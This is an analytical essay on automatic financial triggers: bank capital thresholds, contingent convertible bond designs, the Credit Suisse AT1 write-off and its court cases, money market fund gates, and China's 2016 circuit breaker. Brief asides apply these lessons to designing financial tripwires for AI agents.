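A bank's capital is one of the last figures to reflect a bad loan. The borrower first misses payments, and capital falls only when the bank estimates its loss and sets that amount aside.

Other figures worsened much sooner. In early 2007, nonperforming loans, which are mostly loans with overdue payments, were 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at their healthy peers. A year later, they were 4.5% and 1.25%. According to the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, 45 national banks failed between January 2008 and July 2010. Nearly all had been far above the well capitalized threshold a year before they failed.

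Examiners had often noticed the trouble. They grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), overall and on six components such as management and loan quality. The table combines results from GAO and the inspectors general, whose samples of failed banks differ somewhat:

| Warning | Median days before failure |
|---|---|
| Regulators put the bank on a watch or review list | 631 |
| Examiners gave at least one component a 3 | 459 |
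| Examiners gave the bank an overall 4 or 5 | 275 |
| The bank became undercapitalized | 107 |

These figures make the early warnings look better than they were, because they leave out the banks that got a warning and survived. The inspectors general counted 679 banks that had an overall grade of 4 or 5 but never became undercapitalized during their review. By the end of 2010, 25 of them (4%) had failed, compared with 60% of the banks that did become undercapitalized. Some may have survived because supervisors stepped in. Still, a rule that closed every bank with a bad grade would have closed hundreds that survived. As with loan covenants, an early warning can reasonably start a review, but closing a bank needs stronger evidence.

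### Losses that banks had not yet admitted

Capital also lags because banks help decide when to recognize a loss. Suppose the bank in the example has lost $45 million but admits only $15 million. It reports $45 million of capital against $985 million of assets, a leverage ratio of 4.6%. It therefore counts as adequately capitalized, although its true ratio is 1.6%, which is low enough to require regulators to close it.

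Corrections to banks' quarterly reports suggest that weak banks often overstated their capital. Between 2008 and November 2010, 43% of FDIC-supervised banks with an overall grade of 4, and half of those with a 5, had to make material amendments. The amendments generally lowered reported capital, and banks made them more often after an examination than on their own initiative.

The losses that emerged after failure were much larger. Outside valuers marked down the assets of 190 failed banks by $64.7 billion, from a reported $175 billion. Hidden losses explain only part of the markdown, because the valuers estimated what the assets would fetch in an immediate sale during a slump. But a bank that closes with reported capital of 2% will cost the insurance fund money if its assets are worth even 3% less than it reported.

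Neither set of figures distinguishes deliberate delay from honest optimism about hard-to-value loans. A 2012 study by Harry Huizinga and Luc Laeven gives more reason to suspect deliberate delay. They found that US banks with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities set aside less for bad loans, and that distressed banks used their freedom in classifying those securities to make their accounts look better.

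Any measure of an agent's finances broader than its wallet balance would depend on estimates too. For example, if expected refunds were subtracted from the balance before comparing it with the floor, the agent could stay above the floor by lowering its estimate of refunds.

### Is a late rule still worth having?

The main defence of the rule is that it stops supervisors from waiting even longer. Of the 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, regulators closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Regulators were also now closing banks before their reported capital ran out. Failed banks had median equity of 1.76% of assets one quarter before they failed, compared with minus 1.03% between 1980 and 1994.

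However, losses averaged 25% of assets at institutions that failed from 2006 to 2010, up from about 21% in the earlier period. The FDIC warned that the newer figure was still an estimate, and the two crises differed in many ways. One likely explanation is that these banks had already lost the capital they reported just before closing.

Regulators told GAO that the deadline also helps state supervisors close a bank when they are under pressure to spare it, and that 90 days' notice gives buyers time to inspect the bank and bid more for it. Banks also hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, which may prevent some failures, a benefit that failure statistics don't capture. But an approaching closure deadline can scare off investors who might have rescued the bank.

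How supervisors used their discretion after 2007 also favours having some automatic rule. They had the power to act on early warnings, but GAO found that they often used it late. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. The law also lets regulators treat an unsafely run bank as if it were in the next category down, but the inspectors general found that regulators had used this power only twice. Examiners said that banks' good earnings and capital limited their options, because it is hard to persuade a profitable bank that it is in trouble.

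Regulators still use the rule on small banks that milder measures have failed to fix. The Federal Reserve invoked it against Small Business Bank in July, its third enforcement action against the bank since 2023 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'*). In September, the FDIC said that Old Glory Bank had failed to respond to an earlier warning about its capital (Berry, 2026, *Old Glory Bank is 'severely undercapitalized,' FDIC says*).

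### Other triggers

Supervisors saw the trouble but were slow to act, so one remedy is to make some of the earlier warning signs trigger action automatically. GAO tested several of these signs on the crisis. A large rise in nonperforming loans (one standard deviation) raised a typical bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. A similar rise in the concentration of its lending in a few sectors raised that chance from 2.8% to 3.7%. GAO's model also gave the banks that failed without tripping the rule an average failure risk of about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO took most of its indicators from research on earlier failures rather than choosing them to fit the latest crisis, though it devised the concentration measure itself.

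GAO asked 29 experts from regulators, industry and research about the limits, and 23 wanted to change them in some way. The most popular options were to adjust the thresholds to each bank's risks, to raise them all, and to add a trigger other than capital. Higher thresholds would take effect sooner but would also restrict more healthy banks. New triggers would give banks an incentive to get around them. For example, a bank facing a limit on overdue loans could lend a struggling borrower the money to make its payments.

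American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reports that bankers used GAO's findings to argue that regulators rely too much on capital. Kupiec's *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016) instead recommends a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning that depositors could follow too.

Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 thresholds by one or two percentage points, depending on the category, and added the CET1 test. But capital is still the only automatic trigger, and the threshold for closing a bank has stayed at 2%. Regulators couldn't raise it much on their own, because the statute caps it at 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. That minimum is now 4%, so the cap is 2.6%.

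Regulators have recently loosened one of the thresholds for the very largest banks. To be well capitalized, these banks used to need a 6% supplementary leverage ratio, which also counts some exposures that aren't on the balance sheet. OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) replaces this requirement from April 2026 with a buffer that runs from the 3% minimum up to 4% or lower, depending on the bank. A bank whose ratio falls into the buffer faces gradually tighter limits on dividends and bonuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) notes that the buffer should give an earlier warning than the prompt corrective action categories. The buffer takes effect before a bank reaches the 3% minimum, but later than the old 6% standard did.

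Examiners may also raise fewer early concerns. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC told them to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies want less attention to process and documentation. That could spare healthy banks some pointless criticism. But the inspectors general sampled undercapitalized banks and found that examiners had cited management problems at 87% of them, often weak internal controls or poor board oversight. Examiners might now see some of these problems as matters of process.

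### Failing with healthy capital

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without coming near any of the capital thresholds. Its parent company had reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, nearly twice what a well capitalized bank needs. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic Bank in May, and both had also reported plenty of capital.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds lost value because newer ones paid more. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. The bonds Silicon Valley Bank recorded this way were worth about $15 billion less than its books showed, and its parent company had only about $16 billion of equity.

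The bank disclosed that loss in its accounts, unlike a bank hiding a bad loan. The loss was harmless as long as depositors stayed, since the bonds would eventually pay in full. But most deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. A rule based on quarterly reports that allows 90 days for closure was too slow to stop a two-day run. Credit Suisse collapsed the same month while still meeting its capital requirements.

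Regulators have proposed to close part of this gap. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's March 2026 proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rules*, would make large regional banks include most unrealized gains and losses on bonds they might sell when they measure their capital. The change would be phased in over five years. Silicon Valley Bank had about $2.5 billion of such losses. Its $15 billion of losses on bonds it meant to keep would still not count.

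## Should accounts, market prices or supervisors pull the trigger?

A bank's reported capital often falls too late to serve as an alarm. Economists have argued for about twenty years over what could replace it, mostly when discussing contingent capital. This is bank debt that turns into shares, or loses its value, when the bank hits a trigger. Investors call these bonds CoCos, short for contingent convertibles.

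A CoCo's trigger can depend on a figure the bank reports, a market price set by outsiders, or a supervisor's decision. Anyone designing a tripwire for an AI agent has a similar choice.

### How contingent capital works

Suppose a bank has $1,000 of assets, $920 of deposits, $30 of CoCos and $50 of equity. It loses $35, so its equity drops to $15, or 1.6% of its remaining assets. If the CoCos then turn into shares, the bank no longer owes that $30, and its equity rises to $45, or 4.7%. The bank gets no new cash, but it can now survive larger losses.

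In 2005, the economist Mark Flannery proposed such a bond, which would convert when the market value of a bank's shares fell too low relative to its assets. American Banker's *Contingent Tools Can Fill Capital Gaps* explains that the bank arranges the deal in advance because outside investors are least willing to buy new shares when losses are growing. *Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) adds that an automatic trigger forces regulators to act.

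Banks began to sell CoCos after the 2008 crisis, but with different triggers from the one Flannery had in mind. Lloyds issued one in November 2009 that would convert if the bank's core capital fell to 5% of risk-weighted assets. Rabobank followed in March 2010 with a 7% trigger. Credit Suisse's February 2011 bond also had a 7% trigger, and the Swiss regulator could order conversion at its own discretion.

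The Basel Committee later let banks count certain CoCos as Additional Tier 1 capital, or AT1, which ranks just behind common equity in quality. The trigger had to be a CET1 ratio of at least 5.125%, and some national regulators required 7%. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, most of the CoCos issued by the time of its review were designed to be written down rather than converted into shares.

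### Triggers based on accounts

An accounting trigger is easy to put in a contract and to check afterwards. For example, bondholders can calculate that a bank with €14 billion of CET1 capital and €200 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 7%.

But the bank prepares the accounts. If its capital fell to €13.8 billion, the ratio would be 6.9% and a 7% trigger would trip. Selling €5 billion of loans that carry full risk weight would raise the ratio to 7.08% without any new capital. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) cites Lehman's Repo 105 as a warning that managers can manipulate such figures.

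A 5.125% trigger also leaves little room for a rescue. The minimum CET1 ratio is 4.5%, so the bond helps only once a bank's reported ratio is within 0.625 percentage points of that minimum.

A write-down bond can give the owners of a failing bank a reason to trip the trigger. If the bank in the first example wrote down its CoCos, equity would still rise from $15 to $45, but the existing shareholders would own all of it. An AI agent whose debts disappeared when it fell below a floor would have a similar reason to fall below it on purpose.

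### Triggers based on share prices

Traders reprice a bank's shares all day based on what they expect to happen. Prescott cites Richard Roll's 1984 finding that orange juice futures predicted variations in Florida's weather better than the National Weather Service did. Research has also found that the prices of banks' securities can predict changes in examiners' grades.

Sundaresan and Wang explain why shares are the natural security to watch. If a CoCo protects a bank's ordinary bondholders from losses, the price of ordinary bonds may hardly fall as the bank weakens. Shareholders take losses before the CoCo holders do, so the share price should fall first.

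But the share price also depends on whether traders expect the CoCo to convert. In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, Sundaresan and Wang (2015) argue that a trigger based on the share price can therefore leave two prices consistent with traders' expectations, or none.

Suppose a bank has 100 shares and $100 of CoCos due today. After the bank pays its other debts, $620 remains for the shareholders and CoCo holders together. The CoCos convert into 30 new shares if the share price is $5 or less.

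If traders expect no conversion, the shareholders will own what remains after the bank repays the CoCos:

(620 − 100) / 100 = $5.20

That is above $5, so the CoCos do not convert and the traders are right. If traders instead expect conversion, the bank owes no CoCo debt but has 130 shares:

620 / 130 = $4.77

That is below $5, so the CoCos convert, and again the traders are right. Nothing about the bank itself determines which price will occur.

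Now suppose the CoCos convert into only 10 new shares and the bank has $580 left. If traders expect no conversion, they value the shares at $4.80, which triggers conversion. If they expect conversion, they value the shares at 580 / 110 = $5.27, which is too high to trigger it, so traders turn out to be wrong either way.

To see the cause, write *V* for the money left after other debts, *n* for existing shares, *m* for new shares, *K* for the trigger price and *C* for the CoCos' face value. The two outcomes are consistent under these conditions:

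- No conversion: (V − C)/n > K, which means V > nK + C
- Conversion: V/(n + m) ≤ K, which means V ≤ nK + mK

For exactly one of these to hold at every value of *V*, the two cutoffs have to be the same, which requires

mK = C

In words, the new shares at the trigger price must be worth exactly what the bank owes the CoCo holders. Conversion at the trigger then transfers no value between them and the shareholders. Here that means 20 new shares:

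| New shares | Value at $5 | No conversion is consistent if *V* is | Conversion is consistent if *V* is | Problem range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | above $600 | $550 or less | $550–600: no consistent price |
| 20 | $100 | above $600 | $600 or less | None |
| 30 | $150 | above $600 | $650 or less | $600–650: two consistent prices |

The right number of shares is harder to find before the debt is due, because the CoCos may be worth less than their face value. In an example from Sundaresan and Wang's earlier version, a CoCo with a face value of $10 converts into two shares at a trigger price of $5, so it meets the condition on its due date. A period earlier, the unconverted CoCo is worth only $5.83. The bank's single existing share could then be worth $6.67 without conversion or $4.17 with it. Both prices are consistent, because the first is above the trigger and the second is below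 it. To avoid this, the CoCo would have to convert into 1.166 shares at that point, and possibly into a different number at other times.

The condition also conflicts with one purpose of many CoCo proposals, which is to give existing shareholders a reason to stop managers from taking large risks. Shareholders have that reason if conversion would heavily dilute them, but not if it would transfer no value.

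An AI agent's balance mostly avoids this problem, since $1,000 in a dollar stablecoin is worth about $1,000 whether or not a tripwire is triggered. But suppose an agent holds 10,000 tokens that entitle their owners to part of its future income. Traders might value each token at $0.12 if they expect the agent to keep working and $0.08 if they expect it to be restricted. With a floor of $1,000, the agent would hold $1,200 at the higher price and remain unrestricted, but at the lower price it would hold $800 and be restricted.

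### The replies to Sundaresan and Wang

Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri found that the problem of two prices largely disappears if trading never stops. With 30 new shares, the price after conversion is exactly $5 when *V* is $650. As *V* falls towards $650, traders see conversion coming and pay less for the shares, because nobody would pay $5.50, the value without conversion, for a share that is about to be worth $5. The price therefore reaches $5 just as *V* reaches $650, and the CoCos convert before the bank enters the range where two prices were possible.

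This argument reverses the advice to designers. Glasserman and Nouri argue that a consistent price mainly requires conversion to hurt shareholders, so that expecting conversion pushes the share price towards the trigger. They agree with Sundaresan and Wang that there may be no consistent price if conversion helps shareholders.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) then found an error in the 2015 paper that invalidates its first theorem. They built a model within that paper's framework in which a single consistent price can exist when conversion benefits CoCo holders at shareholders' expense. So, at least in theory, a share-price trigger can work even when conversion hurts shareholders.

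But real stock exchanges close every night and at weekends, and Glasserman and Nouri still found multiple prices in models where trading happens only at intervals. If *V* dropped from $700 to $620 over a weekend, traders couldn't price in conversion as it fell, and on Monday morning they might settle on either $5.20 or $4.77. This gap in the argument matters because banks often fail over weekends.

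### Manipulation and death spirals

When two prices are possible, existing shareholders and CoCo holders gain or lose money depending on which one occurs. In the example with $620 and 30 new shares, conversion cuts the existing shareholders' stake from $520 to $477 and raises the CoCo holders' from $100 to $143. A 4% fall in the share price, from $5.20 to $5, is enough for the CoCo holders to gain that $43.

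CoCo holders could push the share price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying replacements later. If the CoCos convert, the holders can use the new shares to return the ones they borrowed. Shareholders have the opposite incentive, to buy shares and keep the price up.

Sundaresan and Wang cite a fight of this kind from 1994 and 1995. A fund owned options that would pay out if the price of certain Venezuelan government bonds rose to a set level. The fund bought the bonds to push up the price, while the investment bank that had sold the options tried to keep it down. At the height of the fight, about 20% of the outstanding bonds changed hands and the price rose by 10%.

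Flannery's original design removes the gain from crossing the line. As Interfluidity's *Follow-up to “Continuous Bankruptcy”* describes it, the debt converts at the market price on the day, so $100 of CoCos always becomes $100 worth of shares. At a *V* of $580, the share price is $4.80 with or without conversion. But the number of new shares then has no upper limit:

| Share price at conversion | New shares for $100 of CoCos | CoCo holders' stake in the bank |
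|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 20 | 17% |
| $2.00 | 50 | 33% |
| $0.50 | 200 | 67% |

A CoCo holder who expects conversion can short the shares to lower their price and so receive more shares when the bond converts. Shareholders who expect this dilution sell too, which lowers the price further. This happened to some companies in the late 1990s after they issued similar bonds, which investors came to call death-spiral convertibles. A cap on the number of new shares stops the spiral, but below the price where the cap applies, conversion transfers value again.

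### Making the price harder to push

*Why and How to Design a Contingent Convertible Debt Requirement* (Calomiris and Herring, 2011) proposes a trigger based on the market value of a bank's equity, averaged over 90 days. If the share price has been $5.20 and somebody pushes it down to $4.80 for a day, the average falls by less than half a cent. To pull the average down to $5, the manipulator would have to hold the price at $4.80 for 45 days.

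Averaging also delays the response to bad news. If a bank's shares dropped from $10 to $2 and stayed there, the 90-day average would take 57 days to fall below $5. Calomiris and Herring rely on managers to act sooner. Their conversion terms hurt shareholders badly enough that a bank losing money should sell new shares while investors will still buy them. Sundaresan and Wang reply that the option to issue shares doesn't guarantee a single price. That option may still be the best feature of the proposal, because most of the trigger's benefit comes from pushing banks to raise capital before it trips.

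Robert McDonald suggested a dual trigger, under which a bank's CoCos would convert only if its own share price and an index of bank shares had both fallen below set levels. A manipulator would have to move both. Because the index must also fall, a bank that gets into trouble alone can still go bankrupt, so its investors keep a reason to watch it. The Squam Lake group of economists proposed a different pair of conditions. One was an accounting ratio at the bank, which the bank could manage, and the other was a declaration by regulators that the whole financial system is in crisis, which the bank couldn't issue itself.

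Requiring two signals before a tripwire fires reduces false alarms but misses more real emergencies. If each signal independently catches 80% of real emergencies, a rule that requires both catches only 64%.

Prescott discusses a different remedy, in which the number of new shares rises gradually as the price falls. In the example, the CoCos could convert into 20 shares at $5, 30 at $4.50 and 40 at $4, with proportionate numbers in between. At exactly $5 nobody gains or loses, so traders' expectations can't push the price across a gap. At $4 the CoCo holders get $160 in shares for their $100 of debt, so the shareholders of a very weak bank still lose money. Replacing a notch in a tax schedule with a kink follows the same principle. The gradual conversion makes a small push on the price much less profitable, but the designer has to choose a whole schedule instead of one number.

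*Contingent Capital* (Pennacchi, Vermaelen and Wolff, 2010) keeps the threat of heavy dilution but gives shareholders a way to avoid it. Its bond converts at a price far below the trigger, for example into 50 shares at $2 each when the trigger is $5. The existing shareholders may then buy those shares from the CoCo holders for the same $2. If they do, the CoCo holders receive only their $100, so they gain nothing from having pushed the price down. Otherwise, the existing shareholders lose a third of the bank. The design's weakness is that shareholders have to find $100 while the bank is in trouble.

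### Supervisors who read prices

A supervisor could investigate when the share price is low, and convert the CoCos only if the bank itself looked weak. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott showed in 2010 that the price may then lose the information the supervisor needs.

Suppose a supervisor wants to step in at any bank whose shares are worth less than $100, and stepping in would raise their value by $20. If a bank's shares are worth $90 without help, traders who expect help will pay $110. Traders will also pay $110 for shares in a bank that is worth that much and needs no help, so a supervisor who sees that price can't tell the two banks apart. If the supervisor does nothing, the weak bank's shares fall to $90, which shows that it needed help.

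More trading can't solve this, because the traders already know what the bank is worth. The supervisor needs separate information. An examination that estimated the bank's value to within $9 would be enough to distinguish $90 from $110, although too rough to use without the price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott conclude that market prices work best alongside a supervisor's own information and are a poor replacement for it.

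The same could happen with an agent that customers or lenders expect someone to rescue. Its finances might look healthiest when a bailout seemed most likely.

Hardly any real CoCos had converted when economists were debating these designs, so Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, tested them in a laboratory. Students traded shares in a simulated bank under one of three arrangements:

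1. The debt converted automatically when the share price crossed a threshold.
2. A participant playing the regulator saw the share prices, and no other information, and decided whether to convert.
3. The regulator also saw a prediction market, where participants traded a security that paid out only if conversion happened.

In the third arrangement, the extra price is meant to show what traders expect. In the earlier example, a share price of $110 together with a high predicted chance of help would point to the weak bank.

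Prescott reports that 424 undergraduates took part in the experiments in 2010 and 2011. As the theory predicted, under both the automatic trigger and the regulator, debt sometimes converted when it shouldn't have or failed to convert when it should have. Trading was also less efficient, in that shares didn't always end up with the people who valued them most. The prediction market helped somewhat, but errors remained.

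A later experiment suggests that the better choice depends on whether conversion helps or hurts existing shareholders. Davis and Prescott (2017) found that a regulator made fewer errors than a fixed trigger when conversion hurt shareholders, especially when the regulator had private information about the bank or had incentives to leave the debt unconverted. When conversion helped shareholders, the fixed trigger did better in those two settings, and also when the regulator could delay the decision.

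Student traders with small sums at stake may behave differently from investors with billions, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about real banks. The experiments are more useful as a check on the theory. They show that people can't find the right price by reasoning alone when a rule makes two prices possible.

### Credit Suisse

The most important real test in this debate was Credit Suisse in March 2023. The bank had reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, with roughly CHF 35 billion of capital against CHF 250 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its AT1 bonds had triggers of 7% or 5.125%, so it would have had to report about CHF 18 billion more in losses to reach even the higher one.

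Depositors left anyway. On Sunday, March 19, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over the bank with state support. The same day FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, although shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does. *Swiss regulator gives information about Credit Suisse bond writedown* (2023) reports that prices fell sharply the next day across the $275 billion AT1 market.

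The accounting trigger therefore never tripped. FINMA (2023) relied instead on a clause requiring a write-off in a "Viability Event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support. It also relied on an emergency ordinance that the Swiss government had amended that day.

A market trigger would have tripped much earlier. On the last trading day before the rescue, Credit Suisse's market value was about CHF 7 billion, or 3% of its risk-weighted assets and a fifth of its reported capital. A trigger set at 5% of risk-weighted assets would have tripped by the end of 2022. But the same trigger would also have tripped at Deutsche Bank, which recovered after its market value fell to around 3% of its risk-weighted assets in March 2020.

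Investors had also seen the danger. Before the rescue weekend, the AT1 bonds traded at around 30% of face value, according to *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

### The bondholders go to court

About 3,000 bondholders challenged the write-off in some 360 cases. In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in one of them (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's help only kept it supplied with cash. It also held that the order lacked an adequate legal basis and that the emergency provision was unconstitutional.

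Much of the dispute is about whether Credit Suisse was short of capital or only of liquidity, meaning cash it could pay out at once. AT1 bonds absorb losses, but writing them off brings in no cash. In an email on the afternoon of the rescue, the bank itself stated that the bonds' terms didn't allow a write-off.

CDBF finds the court's reading too formal. It argues that depositors were withdrawing their cash because they feared further losses and lacked confidence in the bank's capital. The bank met the legal minimum but no longer had enough capital to persuade depositors to keep their money there. CDBF adds that UBS's board would not have accepted the merger without the write-off unless the state had offered a larger guarantee.

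This seems right as economics, but it is a weaker argument about what the bondholders had agreed to, since a trigger that depends on a general loss of confidence is hard to distinguish from one that depends on the regulator's judgment. If the regulator was meant to have that much discretion, the drafters could have written that plainly into the contract.

FINMA and UBS appealed to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss investors push for UBS to settle over Credit Suisse bond write-off*, nobody can enforce the ruling in the meantime. The lower court has suspended the other cases and hasn't decided whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

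Later decisions have mostly gone against the investors. In March 2026, the Federal Supreme Court refused to let three of them see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). In July, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Switzerland because it had acted as a regulator rather than a private market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).

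The Federal Supreme Court has also backed the government in two related disputes. It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*), and in October it ruled that the government had lawfully cancelled senior managers' bonuses. The bonus ruling may not help FINMA much, because the court relied on an article of the Banking Act that it considered a sufficient legal basis, and the lower court found no such article for the write-off. The AT1 case was still pending in late October, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

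The supervisor's power was clearer in the UK and EU. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that rules there don't require a contractual trigger like Credit Suisse's. Legislation gives the authorities the power to write down or convert AT1 bonds when a bank is failing. Similarly, an overseer who may freeze an AI agent's wallet would do well to settle the grounds for a freeze in advance, since creditors and customers will dispute one that costs them money.

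### Australia gives up on the bonds

Australia's bank regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, decided in December 2024 to stop counting AT1 bonds as capital from January 2027. Banks are to replace the last of the bonds by 2032. The regulator had concluded that AT1 bonds absorb losses only when a bank is close to failure, and that using them in a crisis could bring legal challenges and spread alarm to other banks. Ordinary savers hold an unusually large share of these bonds in Australia, which would make a write-off harder to carry out.

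Large Australian banks had been meeting 1.5 percentage points of their capital requirement with AT1. They will replace it with 1.25 points of Tier 2 debt, a simpler kind of bond that absorbs losses when a bank fails, and 0.25 points of common equity. The regulator must still make a decision before the Tier 2 debt takes losses, while the equity needs no trigger from accounts, market prices or supervisors because shareholders bear each loss as it happens.

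## How do other parties react as a trigger comes near?

If traders expect a bank's CoCos to convert, this can push its share price down to the trigger. Something similar can happen when the trigger isn't based on a share price. If investors know that a fund may lock up their money once a certain figure falls too low, they have a reason to withdraw early, and each withdrawal lowers the figure further.

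### The 30% threshold for money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash, lends it for short periods and lets investors withdraw on any business day. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies. This debt is rarely traded before it falls due, so a fund can't count on selling it to meet heavy withdrawals. In September 2008 a large prime fund lost money on Lehman's debt, and investors rushed to withdraw from prime funds in general.

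The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a reform in 2014 to prevent a repeat, and it took full effect in 2016. If a fund's weekly liquid assets (cash, Treasury securities and anything else that turns into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals or block them for up to ten business days, which is known as a gate. Each fund had to publish this percentage daily. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), the aim was to give panicking investors a "cooling off" period. Commissioner Kara Stein had warned that investors would instead rush to withdraw before a gate closed.

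Suppose a fund has $10 billion, of which $4 billion is liquid. If investors withdraw $1.43 billion and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, $2.57 billion of the remaining $8.57 billion is liquid, or 30%. An investor who expects others to withdraw a seventh of the fund therefore has good reason to withdraw first.

The pandemic tested the rule in March 2020, when institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds in two weeks, about 30% of the money they had there. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared each fund's daily withdrawals with its liquidity ratio two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. In the month before the crisis, the ratio made no detectable difference to withdrawals. During the crisis, funds with a ratio 6.5 percentage points lower had extra withdrawals of 0.9% of the fund per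 day, about a third of the average daily outflow.

The effect was stronger near the threshold. Among funds with ratios of 40% or less, the same 6.5-point difference was associated with extra withdrawals of about 2% a day, a third more than among funds with ratios above 50%.

Li and colleagues have two good reasons to doubt that investors simply preferred funds with more cash. First, funds also published the share of their assets that would turn into cash within one day, which should have mattered even more to investors worried about getting paid. But that figure couldn't trigger a gate, and it had no detectable effect on withdrawals. Second, withdrawals didn't speed up as funds approached 30% in the 2008 run, when there were no gates, although Li and colleagues had to estimate the 2008 ratios from weekly data.

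Investors withdrew about 30% of their money in two weeks both in 2008, without the gate rule, and in the later crisis, with it. The threshold did not prevent a run, and it probably shifted withdrawals towards the funds closest to it. Because the two runs were about the same size, it is harder to tell whether the threshold made the later one larger overall.

No fund imposed a gate. Only one fell below 30%, to 27%, and it didn't charge a fee either. Its investors kept leaving anyway, and it decided to shut down in July.

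### An emergency reserve that funds avoided using

The threshold also changed how fund managers behaved. If exactly 30% of a fund's assets are liquid and investors ask to withdraw $100, the fund can pay only $30 from its liquid assets without falling below the threshold. It has to raise the other $70 by selling debt that few people want to buy.

The SEC found that fund managers appeared to sell longer-term debt partly to keep their liquid-asset ratio above 30%, and these sales added to the stress in markets that had almost frozen. The managers were reluctant to use their emergency liquid assets during the crisis. The fund company Federated Hermes told the SEC that cutting the link between the ratio and the gates would free up another 30% of liquidity in a similar crisis.

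Outside money ended the run. Two prime fund sponsors supported their own funds, according to a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets that the SEC (2021) published for comment. On March 23 the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so they could buy the funds' assets, and funds sold about $53 billion of those assets within seven business days. Withdrawals slowed most at the funds with the lowest ratios.

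In 2023 the SEC removed the link and abolished temporary gates. A fund can still permanently stop withdrawals if its ratio falls below 10% and its board has decided to close the fund. According to the law firm Dechert's *President’s Working Group on Financial Markets Issues Report on Money Market Fund Reform Options*, officials' main worry about such a change was that funds might hold fewer liquid assets if falling below 30% no longer triggered anything. The SEC addressed this by raising the minimum that funds must normally hold from 30% to 50%.

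### China's circuit breaker

Stock markets have a similar device called a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large fall. China introduced one on January 4, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day.

On the first day, trading stopped at about 1:12 p.m., and the market closed at 1:33, about six minutes after trading had resumed (Shine, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*). On January 7, the index hit the 5% line at 9:42 a.m. (HKEX, *關於實施指數熔斷的公告*, 2016) and reached 7% a minute after trading resumed (Kohlmann, *China's regulators change rules*, 2016).

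That evening China's securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker. It denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but said a "magnet effect" had made the fall worse, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. The magnet effect is a price's tendency to move faster towards a known limit as it gets close. Once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry.

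Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing had shrunk for a fifth month, and a ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Taipei Times (2016) reports that trading on January 4 peaked in the last minute before the market closed. This fits the magnet effect, but a burst of selling for any other reason would also have triggered the halt and left the same pattern.

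### How the magnet effect could work

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. During a halt, investors are stuck with the shares they hold, whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes likely, those who don't want to be stuck with so many shares start to sell. Buyers would be stuck too, so they demand a lower price, and the lower price brings the market closer to the halt. Prices therefore swing more as they near the threshold.

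Larger swings make an index much more likely to hit its threshold. Suppose an index is one percentage point above its threshold and has no trend. If its movement over the next hour has a standard deviation of half a point, it has about a 5% chance of touching the threshold in that hour. If nervous selling doubles the standard deviation to one point, the chance rises to about 32%.

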